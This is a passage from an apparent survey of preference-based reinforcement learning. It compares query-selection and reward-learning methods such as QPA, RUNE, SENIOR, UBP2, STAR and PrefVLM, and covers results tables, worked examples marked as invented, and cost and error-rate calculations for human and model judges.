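4. It takes half of the agent's training data from the recent buffer and half from the full replay buffer. Hu and colleagues call this hybrid experience replay.

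Hybrid replay trains the Q-network more on the behaviour the judge has just assessed. Older answers stay in the reward model's training data, so the judge's earlier opinions about falling still affect the learned reward.

Hu and colleagues support the method with a simple bound. If the reward model's average error on the current policy's states and actions is at most ε, and the Q-network adds an error of at most α, then the error in the policy's estimated value is at most

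ε / (1 − γ) + α,

where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 per step can add up to a value error of 1. The bound explains why accuracy matters where the agent goes. But it covers only the actions that the current policy takes, so it doesn't show that the agent will discover a better alternative.

The main experiments used a perfect scripted teacher and five runs per setting. The first six rows below show average return, and the last three show success rates. SURF is the extension of PEBBLE described earlier.

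| Task | Queries | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 60 | 205 | 544 | 672 | 949 |
| Two-legged walking | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah running | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged running | 600 | 167 | 342 | 404 | 660 |
| Four-legged running | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid standing | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
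| Unlock a door | 2,000 | 74% | 51% | 80% | 100% |
| Open a drawer | 3,000 | 58% | 47% | 65% | 92% |
| Open a door | 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |

QPA had the highest average of the three preference-based methods in all 15 combinations of task and budget that Hu and colleagues list. Its advantage over PEBBLE on the walking task is far too large to be due to chance. But on the three robot-arm tasks, QPA's average was only five to seven percentage points higher than PEBBLE's, and the standard deviations were mostly around 40 points, so those results are compatible with no difference.

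QPA also differs from PEBBLE in its replay and its extra training pairs, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of asking about recent behaviour. A separate test isolates it by changing only PEBBLE's selection rule on two-legged walking, two-legged running and cheetah running. The selected clips became much more typical of the current policy, and performance improved considerably. In a small test, two human labellers gave 100 answers on the cheetah task, and QPA again learned more from those answers than PEBBLE did.

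### What recent clips leave out

Suppose an agent has learned to open a drawer by hooking the handle from above, and its last ten trajectories all show this method with small variations. If the judge would rather see the gripper pull from the side, no pair of recent trajectories can reveal that preference. The agent may become very good at a method that the judge would have rejected if shown an alternative.

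Hu and colleagues observed a mild form of this problem. Reducing the buffer from ten trajectories to five didn't always help, and they suggest that clips from a very small buffer are too similar to be informative. A buffer of 50 was too large for four-legged running, apparently because it contained too much outdated behaviour. They used 30 or 60 for the robot-arm tasks.

Mixing in old clips didn't help either. When the program drew 20% or 50% of its queries from the full replay buffer, agents on the walking and running tasks learned less from the same number of answers. Hu and colleagues argue that old data contains good behaviour only by chance, and that new behaviour should come from the agent's own exploration. QPA's learning algorithm rewards the policy for keeping its actions somewhat random, and agents performed worse without this reward. Recent clips are therefore a good source of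 queries only while the agent keeps trying different things.

Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) later reported less favourable results for QPA in *SENIOR*. On six robot-arm tasks with 250 to 1,000 queries, QPA and PEBBLE both averaged 53% success. QPA did much better than PEBBLE at pressing a handle (80% against 42%) but much worse at closing a window (26% against 60%) and unlocking a door (28% against 52%). QPA may have done worse on those two tasks because an agent that has not yet learned to move the object produces recent clips that all show the same failure. With five runs per task, much of the difference may also be due to chance.

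*PB²* (2025) tries to keep queries both recent and varied by training several policies at once. One maximises the learned reward, while the others also earn a bonus for behaving recognisably differently, much like the skills in DIAYN. PB² draws recent trajectories from every policy, so the judge can compare several current ways of doing the task. The extra policies require more computation and simulated experience.

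*DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the selection rule, favouring clips relevant to the current policy and pairs about which the reward model is uncertain. It then uses clustering to avoid repetition within a batch. The paper reports better results than leading methods with the same number of queries, including with teachers that sometimes answer irrationally.

### Exploring where the reward models disagree

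Exploration can continue after the first query, with the judge's answers helping to direct it. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced RUNE, which sends the agent towards behaviour about which its reward models disagree. For each state and action, the agent receives

mean predicted reward + β × standard deviation of the predictions.

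Suppose three reward models give one action rewards of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and another action 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Both actions have a mean reward of 0.5, but the standard deviations are 0.08 and 0.33. RUNE adds β times the standard deviation to the mean. With its starting β of 0.05, the totals are 0.504 and 0.516, so the agent has a slight reason to try the second action. The resulting clips enter the pool, and the judge can settle the models' disagreement.

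The bonus is small, at most 0.06 per step with three models and this β, because the predicted rewards lie between −1 and 1. It mostly affects choices between actions that the reward model rates about equally, although small bonuses can add up over many steps. The bonus also shrinks during training as β decays. At the middle of the three decay rates that Liang and colleagues tried, β halves about every 6,900 training steps.

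Adding RUNE to PEBBLE raised the average success rate from 86% to 99% at closing a window and from 80% to 100% at closing a door, both with 500 queries, and from 64% to 80% at unlocking a door with 2,500 queries. The entire door-closing improvement comes from a single run, since the reported standard deviation shows that four of PEBBLE's five runs on that task succeeded completely and one failed completely. Improvement across several tasks is therefore better evidence than any one of these figures.

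Liang and colleagues also tried adding three novelty bonuses to PEBBLE, based on state entropy, errors in predicting the next state, and disagreement between such predictions. All three sped up learning, but RUNE was faster still on every task they compared. This suggests that it helps to explore where the judge's opinion is unknown, not only where the agent has rarely been.

They also found that RUNE's reward model was closer to the true reward than PEBBLE's, but they measured this on states from a random policy. Hu and colleagues' reasoning implies that accuracy on those states matters little to a trained agent, so the success rates are better evidence. RUNE also starts with PEBBLE's 9,000 steps of pre-training, so its results show the benefit of exploring during training as well as before it.

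### Clear movement and preferred places

Ni and colleagues combined an exploration bonus with a rule for choosing pairs of clips in which the gripper clearly moves, and moves differently in each clip.

1. The program draws random pairs from the replay buffer.
2. For each clip, it estimates how densely the gripper's positions cluster together.
3. It keeps the 30% of pairs with the least clustering, which should show the most movement.
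4. It finds the main direction of movement in each clip and picks the pairs whose directions are least alike.

The movement score is 1 divided by the sum of the densities at all positions in both clips. For clips of 50 steps, measured in one dimension with a smoothing width of 1, a gripper that never moves contributes about 20 to the sum, and one whose positions are all far apart contributes about 0.4. Two moving clips score 1.25, two still clips 0.025, and one of each 0.049, so the rule almost never selects a pair in which only one gripper moves. The rule removes many uninformative clips early in training, but it is a poor choice for a task that requires the robot to hold still at the right moment.

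To compute the direction score, the program finds the gripper's main direction of movement by principal component analysis, which identifies an axis but not which way the gripper moved along it. The sign of the result is therefore arbitrary, so the published formula could give the best possible score to two clips of the same movement unless the program fixes the sign in some other way.

The exploration bonus at each gripper position grows with how common the position is in the judge's preference data (its preference density) divided by how common it is in the agent's experience (its visit density). If two positions both have a preference density of 0.4, and their visit densities are 0.1 and 0.8, the ratios are 4 and 0.5, so the agent gets a larger bonus for visiting the first. In a test on locking a door, SENIOR's agent was concentrating on the area around the lock by 200,000 steps, while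 RUNE's agent showed no obvious focus there.

Ni and colleagues added their method to PEBBLE and to MRN, which extends PEBBLE by also adjusting the reward model according to how well the Q-network fits the judge's preferences.

| Method | Average success after 500,000 steps | After 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 48% | 53% |
| PEBBLE with SENIOR | 76% | 86% |
| MRN | 50% | 54% |
| MRN with RUNE | 59% | 70% |
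| MRN with SENIOR | 88% | 97% |

The selection rule and the exploration bonus each improved on MRN when used alone, and agents learned most efficiently with both. The gains are large, but a perfect scripted teacher judged the pairs, so the experiments don't test the claim that people find pairs with distinct movement easier to judge. The agents also began with PEBBLE's pre-training.

The researchers then took the best policy each method had learned in simulation and ran it on a physical robot arm without further training, with 20 attempts per task. SENIOR succeeded in 85% of attempts at opening a door (the best competing result was 55%), 100% at closing it (100%), 90% at opening a box (55%) and 60% at closing the box (35%). Every method had opened the simulated door in at least 95% of attempts, so this test mainly measures how well finished policies transferred to a real robot.

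### Planning towards uncertainty from the start

*UBP2* starts without recorded behaviour or pretrained models and makes exploration part of the agent's planning from the first step. It learns how the environment responds to actions and uses this to simulate sequences of 7 or 11 steps. At each step, the planner samples 512 action sequences, keeps the best 64 and refines them over six rounds. The agent carries out the first action of the resulting sequence, then plans again.

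A sequence's score is the sum of its predicted reward, the estimated value of its final state, and bonuses for uncertainty about the reward, the environment and that value. This is called optimistic planning because the agent treats what it doesn't know as potentially good.

UBP2 also ranks candidate pairs from the whole replay buffer, including old clips. Each reward model predicts the probability that the first clip will be preferred, and the pair's score is the mean of these predictions plus their standard deviation. The table applies this formula to some of the invented pairs from the section on choosing pairs.

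| Predictions that the first clip wins | UBP2 score | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.90, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.70 | 1.03 | 0.14 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.30 (the previous pair in reverse order) | 0.24 | 0.14 |

A pair whose answer is already known can outrank the most informative pair. The score also depends on the order of the clips, and the expected winner will usually come first. The program should therefore shuffle the clips before showing them, to guard against position bias.

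Despite these oddities, the rule did better than disagreement and entropy on the difficult tasks used to compare them. This may be partly because high-scoring pairs usually contrast a promising clip with a poor one. The paper didn't compare the rule with QPA's, so it doesn't show whether searching the whole buffer is better than asking about recent behaviour.

The main experiments used ten robot-arm tasks, a simulated judge, and budgets of 500 to 10,000 queries. The figures are success rates averaged over all of training, so they depend on how fast the agent learns as well as how good its final policy is.

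| Task | UBP2 | UBP2 without optimism | RUNE | MRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a door | 98% | 96% | 92% | 94% |
| Open a drawer | 78% | 44% | 36% | 38% |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 36% | 1% | 36% | 28% |
| Hammer a nail | 30% | 15% | 5% | 8% |
| Average of all ten tasks | 76% | 63% | 61% | 62% |

### Must the variety come first?

These results count against the claim that an agent needs a separate exploration stage before the first query. *UBP2* has no such stage and outperformed methods whose published versions include one. Even the version without optimism, which also lacks this stage, matched their average.

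The results don't show that variety is unnecessary. UBP2's settings call for new queries every 2,500 steps, so the agent has probably explored for about that long before the judge sees anything. The reward model is still untrained at that point, but the agent's uncertainty about the environment already leads it to new situations. The version without optimism did almost as well at closing a door, which random movement can achieve, but nearly always failed at sweeping.

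The ablations support the same conclusion. Removing the bonus for uncertainty about the environment lowered the average from 76% to 70%, while removing the one for uncertainty about the reward lowered it only to 75.5%. The environment bonus was more useful and, like the novelty reward in PEBBLE's pre-training, needs no judge. These comparisons used few runs, so the exact differences are uncertain.

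UBP2 also learns a model of its environment, which RUNE and MRN do not, so a comparison with them can't isolate the effect of leaving out pre-training. A direct test would run UBP2 with and without pre-training for the same total number of steps. The advantage may also be smaller with camera images, since a method without an environment model did better than UBP2 on a cheetah task that used them.

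### When the most informative pair changes nothing

An answer may give information about the reward without changing the best policy, so Yang and colleagues seek information about the policy instead. A hypothetical example shows how this affects the choice between old and recent clips.

A robot has learned to walk with long or short steps. The judge values one of these gaits at 10.5 points and the other at 9.5, but to the learner, either is equally likely to be the better one. The pool also contains clips of two old falls, both worth about −10. One is 3 points better than the other, but it is unknown which. The pool's last clip is an old one of a trot, which is equally likely to be worth 12 points or 7. Its expected value is 9.5, compared with 10 for the walk, so the current policy doesn't use it. For simplicity, the last row treats the current walk as worth exactly 10.

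| Pair | Information gain | Best behaviour after the answer | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two old falls | 0.72 bits | Walking, whatever the judge says | 0 |
| Long steps and short steps | 0.16 bits | The gait the judge chose | 0.23 points |
| Old trot and current walk | 0.60 bits | Trotting if the judge chose it, otherwise walking | 0.81 points |

A rule that maximises information gain picks the two falls, and the policy stays the same whatever the answer. A rule limited to recent clips picks the two gaits, which helps a little. It can't pick the most valuable pair, because the robot hasn't trotted since its early exploration.

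## What better queries cost and what they save

Before a person can compare a robot's earlier trot with its current walk, the robot has to explore long enough to trot, a program has to find the clip of the trot, and the person has to watch it. A method that reduces the work in one of these steps often adds work to another.

| Cost | Reported example |
|---|---|
| Judge's time | Three to five seconds per answer (Christiano and colleagues) |
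| Wrong answers | On most Atari games, human answers were often worth about as much as 40% fewer scripted ones (Christiano and colleagues) |
| Exploration | 10,000 steps before the first query (Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE) |
| Choosing pairs | Three reward models score ten candidate pairs for each pair shown (Christiano and colleagues) |
| Waiting | About 45 seconds to generate each query (Bıyık and colleagues' robot-arm study) |

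### Hours, queries and dollars

In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, people spent between 30 minutes and 5 hours judging clips for each task. The contractors also had to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging it, which is as long as it takes to answer 60 to 100 queries.

Lee and colleagues needed at most an hour of human time per behaviour with PEBBLE. They judged one-second clips themselves, using 50 queries to teach a cart to swing up a pole, 50 for a backflip, and 200 to make a four-legged robot wave a front leg. They used another 200 to teach a two-legged walker to use both legs, whereas an agent trained on the benchmark's own reward had earned the maximum score while walking on one leg.

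Christiano and colleagues used 900 queries to teach the backflip in 2017, 18 times as many as PEBBLE needed. The comparison is rough because nobody scored the backflips on a common scale, and PEBBLE changed the learning algorithm as well as the first clips. In both cases the researchers judged the clips themselves and knew what a promising failure looked like, so a newcomer might need more queries.

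In an Atari run priced by Christiano and colleagues, about 5,000 answers took five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while a day of computing cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of answers further would bring diminishing returns, which holds when labour is cheap. If the judge were a surgeon paid $200 an hour (an invented rate), the same answers would cost $1,000, and halving their number would save enough to pay for 20 days of computing.

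### The price of a wrong answer

Suppose the learner considers both answers to a query equally likely, and the judge gives the wrong one at random with probability e. The answer then carries

1 − H(e) bits, where H(e) = −e · log₂ e − (1 − e) · log₂(1 − e).

| Error rate | Bits per answer | Answers needed to match one perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
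| 20% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 34 |

A judge who errs 30% of the time therefore has to answer about 4.5 times as many queries as one who errs 10% of the time. Even a 20% error rate almost doubles the number needed at 10%. If early clips are as hard to judge as they seem, the judge spends most of their time on these extra queries.

The human results from 2017 fit the upper part of the table. In the robotics tasks, the least efficient human answers were worth half as much as scripted ones, which would correspond to an error rate of 11% if random errors were the only cause. On Atari, human answers were worth 40% less than scripted ones, which would correspond to 8%. Christiano and colleagues suspected other causes too, such as contractors disagreeing with each other or working at an uneven pace. These figures are also averages over whole runs, so the error rate on the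 first clips could have been much higher.

By this arithmetic, 10% errors should roughly double the number of answers needed. But in B-Pref, Lee and colleagues found that a 10% error rate often hurt performance badly. One likely reason is that the formula assumes a learner that accounts for errors, and the algorithms in B-Pref did not. If a judge prefers the clearly better clip nine times out of ten, the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is lowest at a predicted gap of ln 9, or about 2.2, even if the true gap is 5. A model that includes a 10% error rate can fit the same answers with the larger gap. Christiano and colleagues included random answers in their model, which may be why their agents coped better with human mistakes.

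### When exploration pays for itself

Exploring before the first query is worthwhile if

(exploration steps − later training steps saved) × price per step < answers saved × price per answer.

In PEBBLE's ablation on the four-legged robot, exploration probably saved more training steps than it used, even without counting any reduction in the number of human answers needed. Lee and colleagues included the 10,000 exploration steps in their learning curves, and the agent still learned faster than the one without exploration.

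Exploration in a simulator would be cheap even if it saved no training steps. The Atari runs took 50 million steps for about $25, so 10,000 steps of exploration would cost half a cent. One answer cost 0.7 cents, so saving a single answer would cover the expense. PEBBLE's algorithm does more computation per step. If its steps cost 100 times as much (an invented factor), exploration would cost 50 cents and have to save 70 answers to break even, which is 5% of the 1,400 that PEBBLE used in its main ablation. At the same price per step, a million steps of skill discovery would cost $50 and have to save about 6,900 answers. Long pre-training can therefore cost more than it saves even in simulation, unless the agent reuses its skills for several tasks.

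A physical robot changes the result. All the prices in this example are invented.

- The robot takes ten steps per second, and resetting it after falls doubles the time, so 10,000 steps take 33 minutes.
- The robot and its supervisor cost $60 an hour, which makes exploration cost $33.
- The judge earns $20 an hour and needs five seconds per answer, so an answer costs 2.8 cents.

Exploration then has to save 1,200 answers to break even if the robot can work while the judge answers. If the robot stands idle instead, each answer also costs 8.3 cents in robot time, and the break-even point falls to 300 answers. A 1% chance of $5,000 in damage would add $50 to the expected cost of exploring, which would raise the break-even point from 1,200 to 3,000 answers.

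Exploration could still be worthwhile if it made the judge's answers more reliable. If varied clips reduced the judge's error rate from 30% to 10%, training would need 78% fewer answers. Leaving out the risk of damage and the idle time, exploration on this robot would then be worthwhile for any task that would otherwise need more than about 1,550 answers. Nobody has measured whether exploration reduces human errors by that much, so the assumed reduction is the least certain number in the calculation and also one of the most important.

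### How long a clip should be

Christiano and colleagues found that short clips didn't take proportionally less time to judge, because people needed a while just to understand what was happening. For longer clips, judging time grew roughly in line with length. They chose the shortest clips for which this was true, which were one to two seconds long.

An invented example shows why clips of medium length can be best. One robot earns 1 point more per second than another, and the judge's answer shows which of two candidate rewards is correct. The judge needs at least three seconds for any comparison, and clips longer than 1.5 seconds take two seconds of judging per second of video.

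| Clip length | Reward gap | Judging time | Bits per answer | Bits per minute of judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1 | 3 s | 0.16 | 3.2 |
| 2.4 s | 2.4 | 4.8 s | 0.59 | 7.3 |
| 5 s | 5 | 10 s | 0.94 | 5.7 |
| 8 s | 8 | 16 s | 0.996 | 3.7 |

Longer clips let the difference between the two behaviors add up, but each answer still gives at most one bit. Christiano and colleagues likewise found in their experiments that longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame.

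The example assumes that one robot is steadily better. When movement is random, the reward differences between two clips partly cancel over time. If the differences at each step are independent, making the clips four times as long only doubles the typical gap between them. Longer clips therefore help less with an untrained agent than with one that already moves with some consistency.

In PEBBLE's ablation on the four-legged robot, the agent also learned more from comparisons of many-step segments than from comparisons of single steps. Lee and colleagues suggest that longer segments give the reward model more context. Their scripted teacher can compare single steps perfectly, so the advantage didn't come from fewer labeling errors. Longer clips would probably help a human teacher even more, since a single frame of a robot in mid-air doesn't show whether it is jumping or falling.

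### When to ask, and how many at once

Christiano and colleagues made more queries early on and fewer later. In the robotics tasks, the query rate had halved after two million steps. They wanted a good reward model from the start but needed to keep some queries for the new situations that a better agent would reach.

PEBBLE uses the same number of queries in every round, and in B-Pref, Lee and colleagues gained little by moving queries earlier or later. If the agents have already explored and the judge makes few errors, the schedule can therefore mostly depend on when the judge is available. However, agents did badly in 2017 experiments when all their queries came at the start.

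Larger batches can save the judge time but reduce the information in each answer. In the right-or-left example, two questions about 3 m pairs, both chosen in advance, yield 0.88 bits in total. If the program waits for the first answer before choosing the second question, it could switch to something else, such as energy use, and get up to 1.44 bits in total.

Choosing queries one at a time can easily take more of the judge's time than it saves. If a program takes 45 seconds to generate each query and the judge takes four seconds to answer it, the judge answers about 73 queries an hour, compared with 900 when the queries are ready in advance. Each answer would have to be 12 times as informative to make up for the wait. A moderate batch of deliberately different pairs is usually a better compromise.

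Christiano and colleagues avoided most of the waiting by letting the agent train while people judged. Their instructions still told contractors to wait a minute and refresh the page if the server ran out of clips. The arrangement also made training depend on when people worked. Progress on one robotics task was irregular because a contractor had not kept to the usual schedule. The researchers also suspected that bursts of answers had covered too narrow a range of behaviour.

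### Asking only when the answer is uncertain

A program can also save judge time by leaving many pairs unjudged. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, worked out how much this reduces performance. Their main algorithm assumes that rewards and the environment's dynamics are linear in known features.

1. The program estimates the reward weights from the answers so far and adds random noise, with more noise where the answers have revealed less. It also adds noise to its estimates of future reward.
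2. It computes the best policy under these noisy estimates and records one trajectory from it and one from the previous round's policy.
3. It draws pairs of reward models from the same noisy distribution and calculates how much they disagree, on average, about the reward gap between the two trajectories.
4. It asks the judge only if this disagreement exceeds a threshold ε.

Suppose the only feature is distance, and the learner's estimate of its weight has a standard deviation of 1. The average disagreement is then 1.13 times the difference in distance in metres, or 0.11 for a pair that differs by 10 cm and 3.4 for a pair that differs by 3 m. With a threshold of 0.5, the program queries the judge about the 3 m pair and skips the 10 cm pair. If an agent's clips all looked alike, the program would make no queries, and the agent would keep exploring because the noise in its estimates still makes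 it try new things. This reduces the number of queries but uses more environment steps.

Wu and Sun measure performance by regret, the total reward lost compared with always following the best policy. Over T rounds, with ε set to T^(−β) and β between 0 and 1/2, regret grows as T^(1−β) and the number of queries as T^(2β), ignoring logarithms and other factors. For 10,000 rounds this gives:

| β | Threshold ε | Regret, order of magnitude | Queries, order of magnitude |
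|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1/2 | 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 |

For a fixed number of rounds T, halving the regret takes four times as many queries. An earlier lower bound for a simpler problem shows that no algorithm can achieve a better trade-off in T for every task.

The numbers in the table don't give a realistic estimate of how many queries are needed, because the omitted factors are large. The bound on queries grows with at least the fourth power of the number of features, so going from 10 features to 20 multiplies it by 16 or more. The bound is still useful for planning because it shows that the last improvements in behaviour require the most answers.

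Wu and Sun's algorithm also saves computation. They point out that methods like that of Zhan and colleagues have to search for the two policies that differ most in a given direction, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. Their own algorithm needs only standard planning methods and can run in polynomial time under the Bradley-Terry model.

### Getting more from each answer

Researchers can also improve how the reward model is trained without changing the queries. SURF, the extension of PEBBLE that crops judged clips and labels some pairs itself, requires only extra computation, but it can spread errors. If a judge preferred a clip because of one jump, a shorter piece without the jump may not deserve the same label. The reward model can also be confident but wrong, in which case SURF trains it on its own mistake. REED also trains the reward model to predict how the environment changes after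 an action, which requires no judge.

A more recent approach limits how strongly a few answers can influence the reward model. *STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) changes the target for the preferred clip from 1 to 1 − ε and for the other clip from 0 to ε, where ε is a small constant unrelated to Wu and Sun's threshold. Training with the usual targets keeps increasing the predicted gap between the clips without limit, but with the softened targets the loss is lowest at a gap of ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is 4.6 for ε = 0.01 and 2.2 for ε = 0.1.

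STAR also computes a second, cautious estimate of future reward using only stored transitions, and keeps the policy close to what that estimate supports. This should stop the agent from pursuing rewards that the networks predict by mistake. On the cheetah task, STAR overestimated future reward by 7%, compared with 32% for SURF.

| Task | Neither change | Softened targets only | Cautious estimate only | Both |
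|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah running (return) | 492 | 580 | 609 | 714 |
| Open a window (success) | 10% | 41% | 50% | 65% |
| Sweep an object into a hole (success) | 42% | 51% | 60% | 81% |

Every method received the same number of answers on a given task, with 100 for the cheetah and window tasks and 4,000 for sweeping. On six tasks with a perfect scripted teacher, STAR averaged 94% of the performance of an agent trained on the true reward, compared with 70% for MRN, 53% for PEBBLE and 43% for SURF. All four methods explored before the first query and chose uncertain pairs, so the comparison shows how much performance depends on what happens after the judge answers. SURF scored lowest here, but its benefit varies by task. Hu and colleagues had found it better than PEBBLE at walking but worse on robot-arm tasks.

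With people as judges, Bai and colleagues taught four new behaviours, including a backflip and a high jump, with 50 queries each.

Softening the targets, known as label smoothing, did not help with wrong answers from judges in B-Pref. It softens correct and incorrect labels equally, so it gives the reward model no way to distinguish them. In STAR, the labels were correct and the problem was overconfidence. Bai and colleagues found that a larger ε worked best for tasks with few answers, and a smaller one for tasks with many.

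### A model for most pairs, a person for the rest

Instead of making each human answer go further, a program can collect most of its answers from a model. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Preference VLM*, did this with a vision-language model called LIV, which scores how well an image matches a description such as "open the door". Their method, PrefVLM, adds up the scores over each clip and labels the clip with the higher total as better. It then compares each label with the reward model's own prediction, using the quantity

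−ln(probability that the reward model gives to the chosen clip).

With invented thresholds of 0.5 and 2.3, the program would treat the labels like this:

- If the reward model gives the chosen clip a probability above 61%, the program keeps the label.
- If the probability is below 10%, it assumes the label is wrong and reverses it.
- If the probability is in between, the pair may go to a person, up to a fixed budget.

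The person's answers train the reward model. They also adjust two small layers on top of the vision-language model, which should improve its later labels.

On five robot-arm tasks, PrefVLM with 1,000 human labels matched PEBBLE with 2,000. At three to five seconds per label, that saves 50 to 83 minutes of judging per task. When Ghosh and colleagues reused a model already adjusted on a related task, such as closing a window before learning to open one, 500 labels were enough, not counting those for the earlier task. If the earlier task took 1,000, the two together would need 1,500 labels instead of PEBBLE's 4,000.

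Asking people about the uncertain pairs worked better than asking about random ones, but people may also find the uncertain pairs hardest. If their error rate rose from 10% to 21% on these pairs, each answer would carry half as much information, enough to cancel the benefit of asking half as many questions. An experiment that records how quickly and accurately people answer the selected pairs would settle this.

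The adjusted model can also become outdated. Ghosh and colleagues trained it to identify which action led from one image to the next, as well as on human answers. Without this extra task, success rose at first and then fell. They attribute the fall to the human answers being about a weak policy, which meant the model couldn't apply them to the better behaviour that came later.

### When many cheap answers win

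A cheap judge is worth using if it costs less per bit of information than a more accurate one. If a person charges 0.7 cents per answer and errs 10% of the time, a model that errs 30% of the time is the better buy if it costs less than 0.16 cents per answer. A model that errs 40% of the time would have to cost less than 0.04 cents. The programs that turn these answers into rewards also have to allow for the higher error rate.

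This calculation assumes that errors are random and independent. If they are, repeating a question helps, and the majority of nine answers with a 30% error rate is right 90% of the time. Voting ignores the margin, so five to four counts the same as nine to nothing. A program that fits all the answers together can do better.

Asking the same model nine times may not give nine independent answers. A model that always picks the image with the gripper on the left will make the same mistake each time. Shuffling the clips helps reduce position bias, but it doesn't correct errors that come from misinterpreting the task.

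Filtering can amplify labeling errors. This happened when Ghosh and colleagues used the vision-language model's labels without any human answers, and agents failed to learn the tasks. The filter accepts labels that agree with the reward model, so if the reward model has learned a consistent mistake, the mistaken labels pass and the program may reverse the correct ones.

However, human input is not always necessary. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, agents learned well when a stronger model compared pairs of images directly and supplied all the answers. The failure in PrefVLM's ablation therefore reflects the quality of that particular scorer more than a general weakness of model judges.

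A small test can show which case applies before anyone buys thousands of labels. Having a person and the model judge the same 100 pairs takes the person five to eight minutes and measures how often they disagree to within about nine percentage points. The pattern of disagreement matters as much as the rate. If the mistakes are scattered over all kinds of pairs, the remedy is to collect more answers. If they are concentrated on one kind, such as pairs in which the drawer stays shut, those pairs need a different judge.
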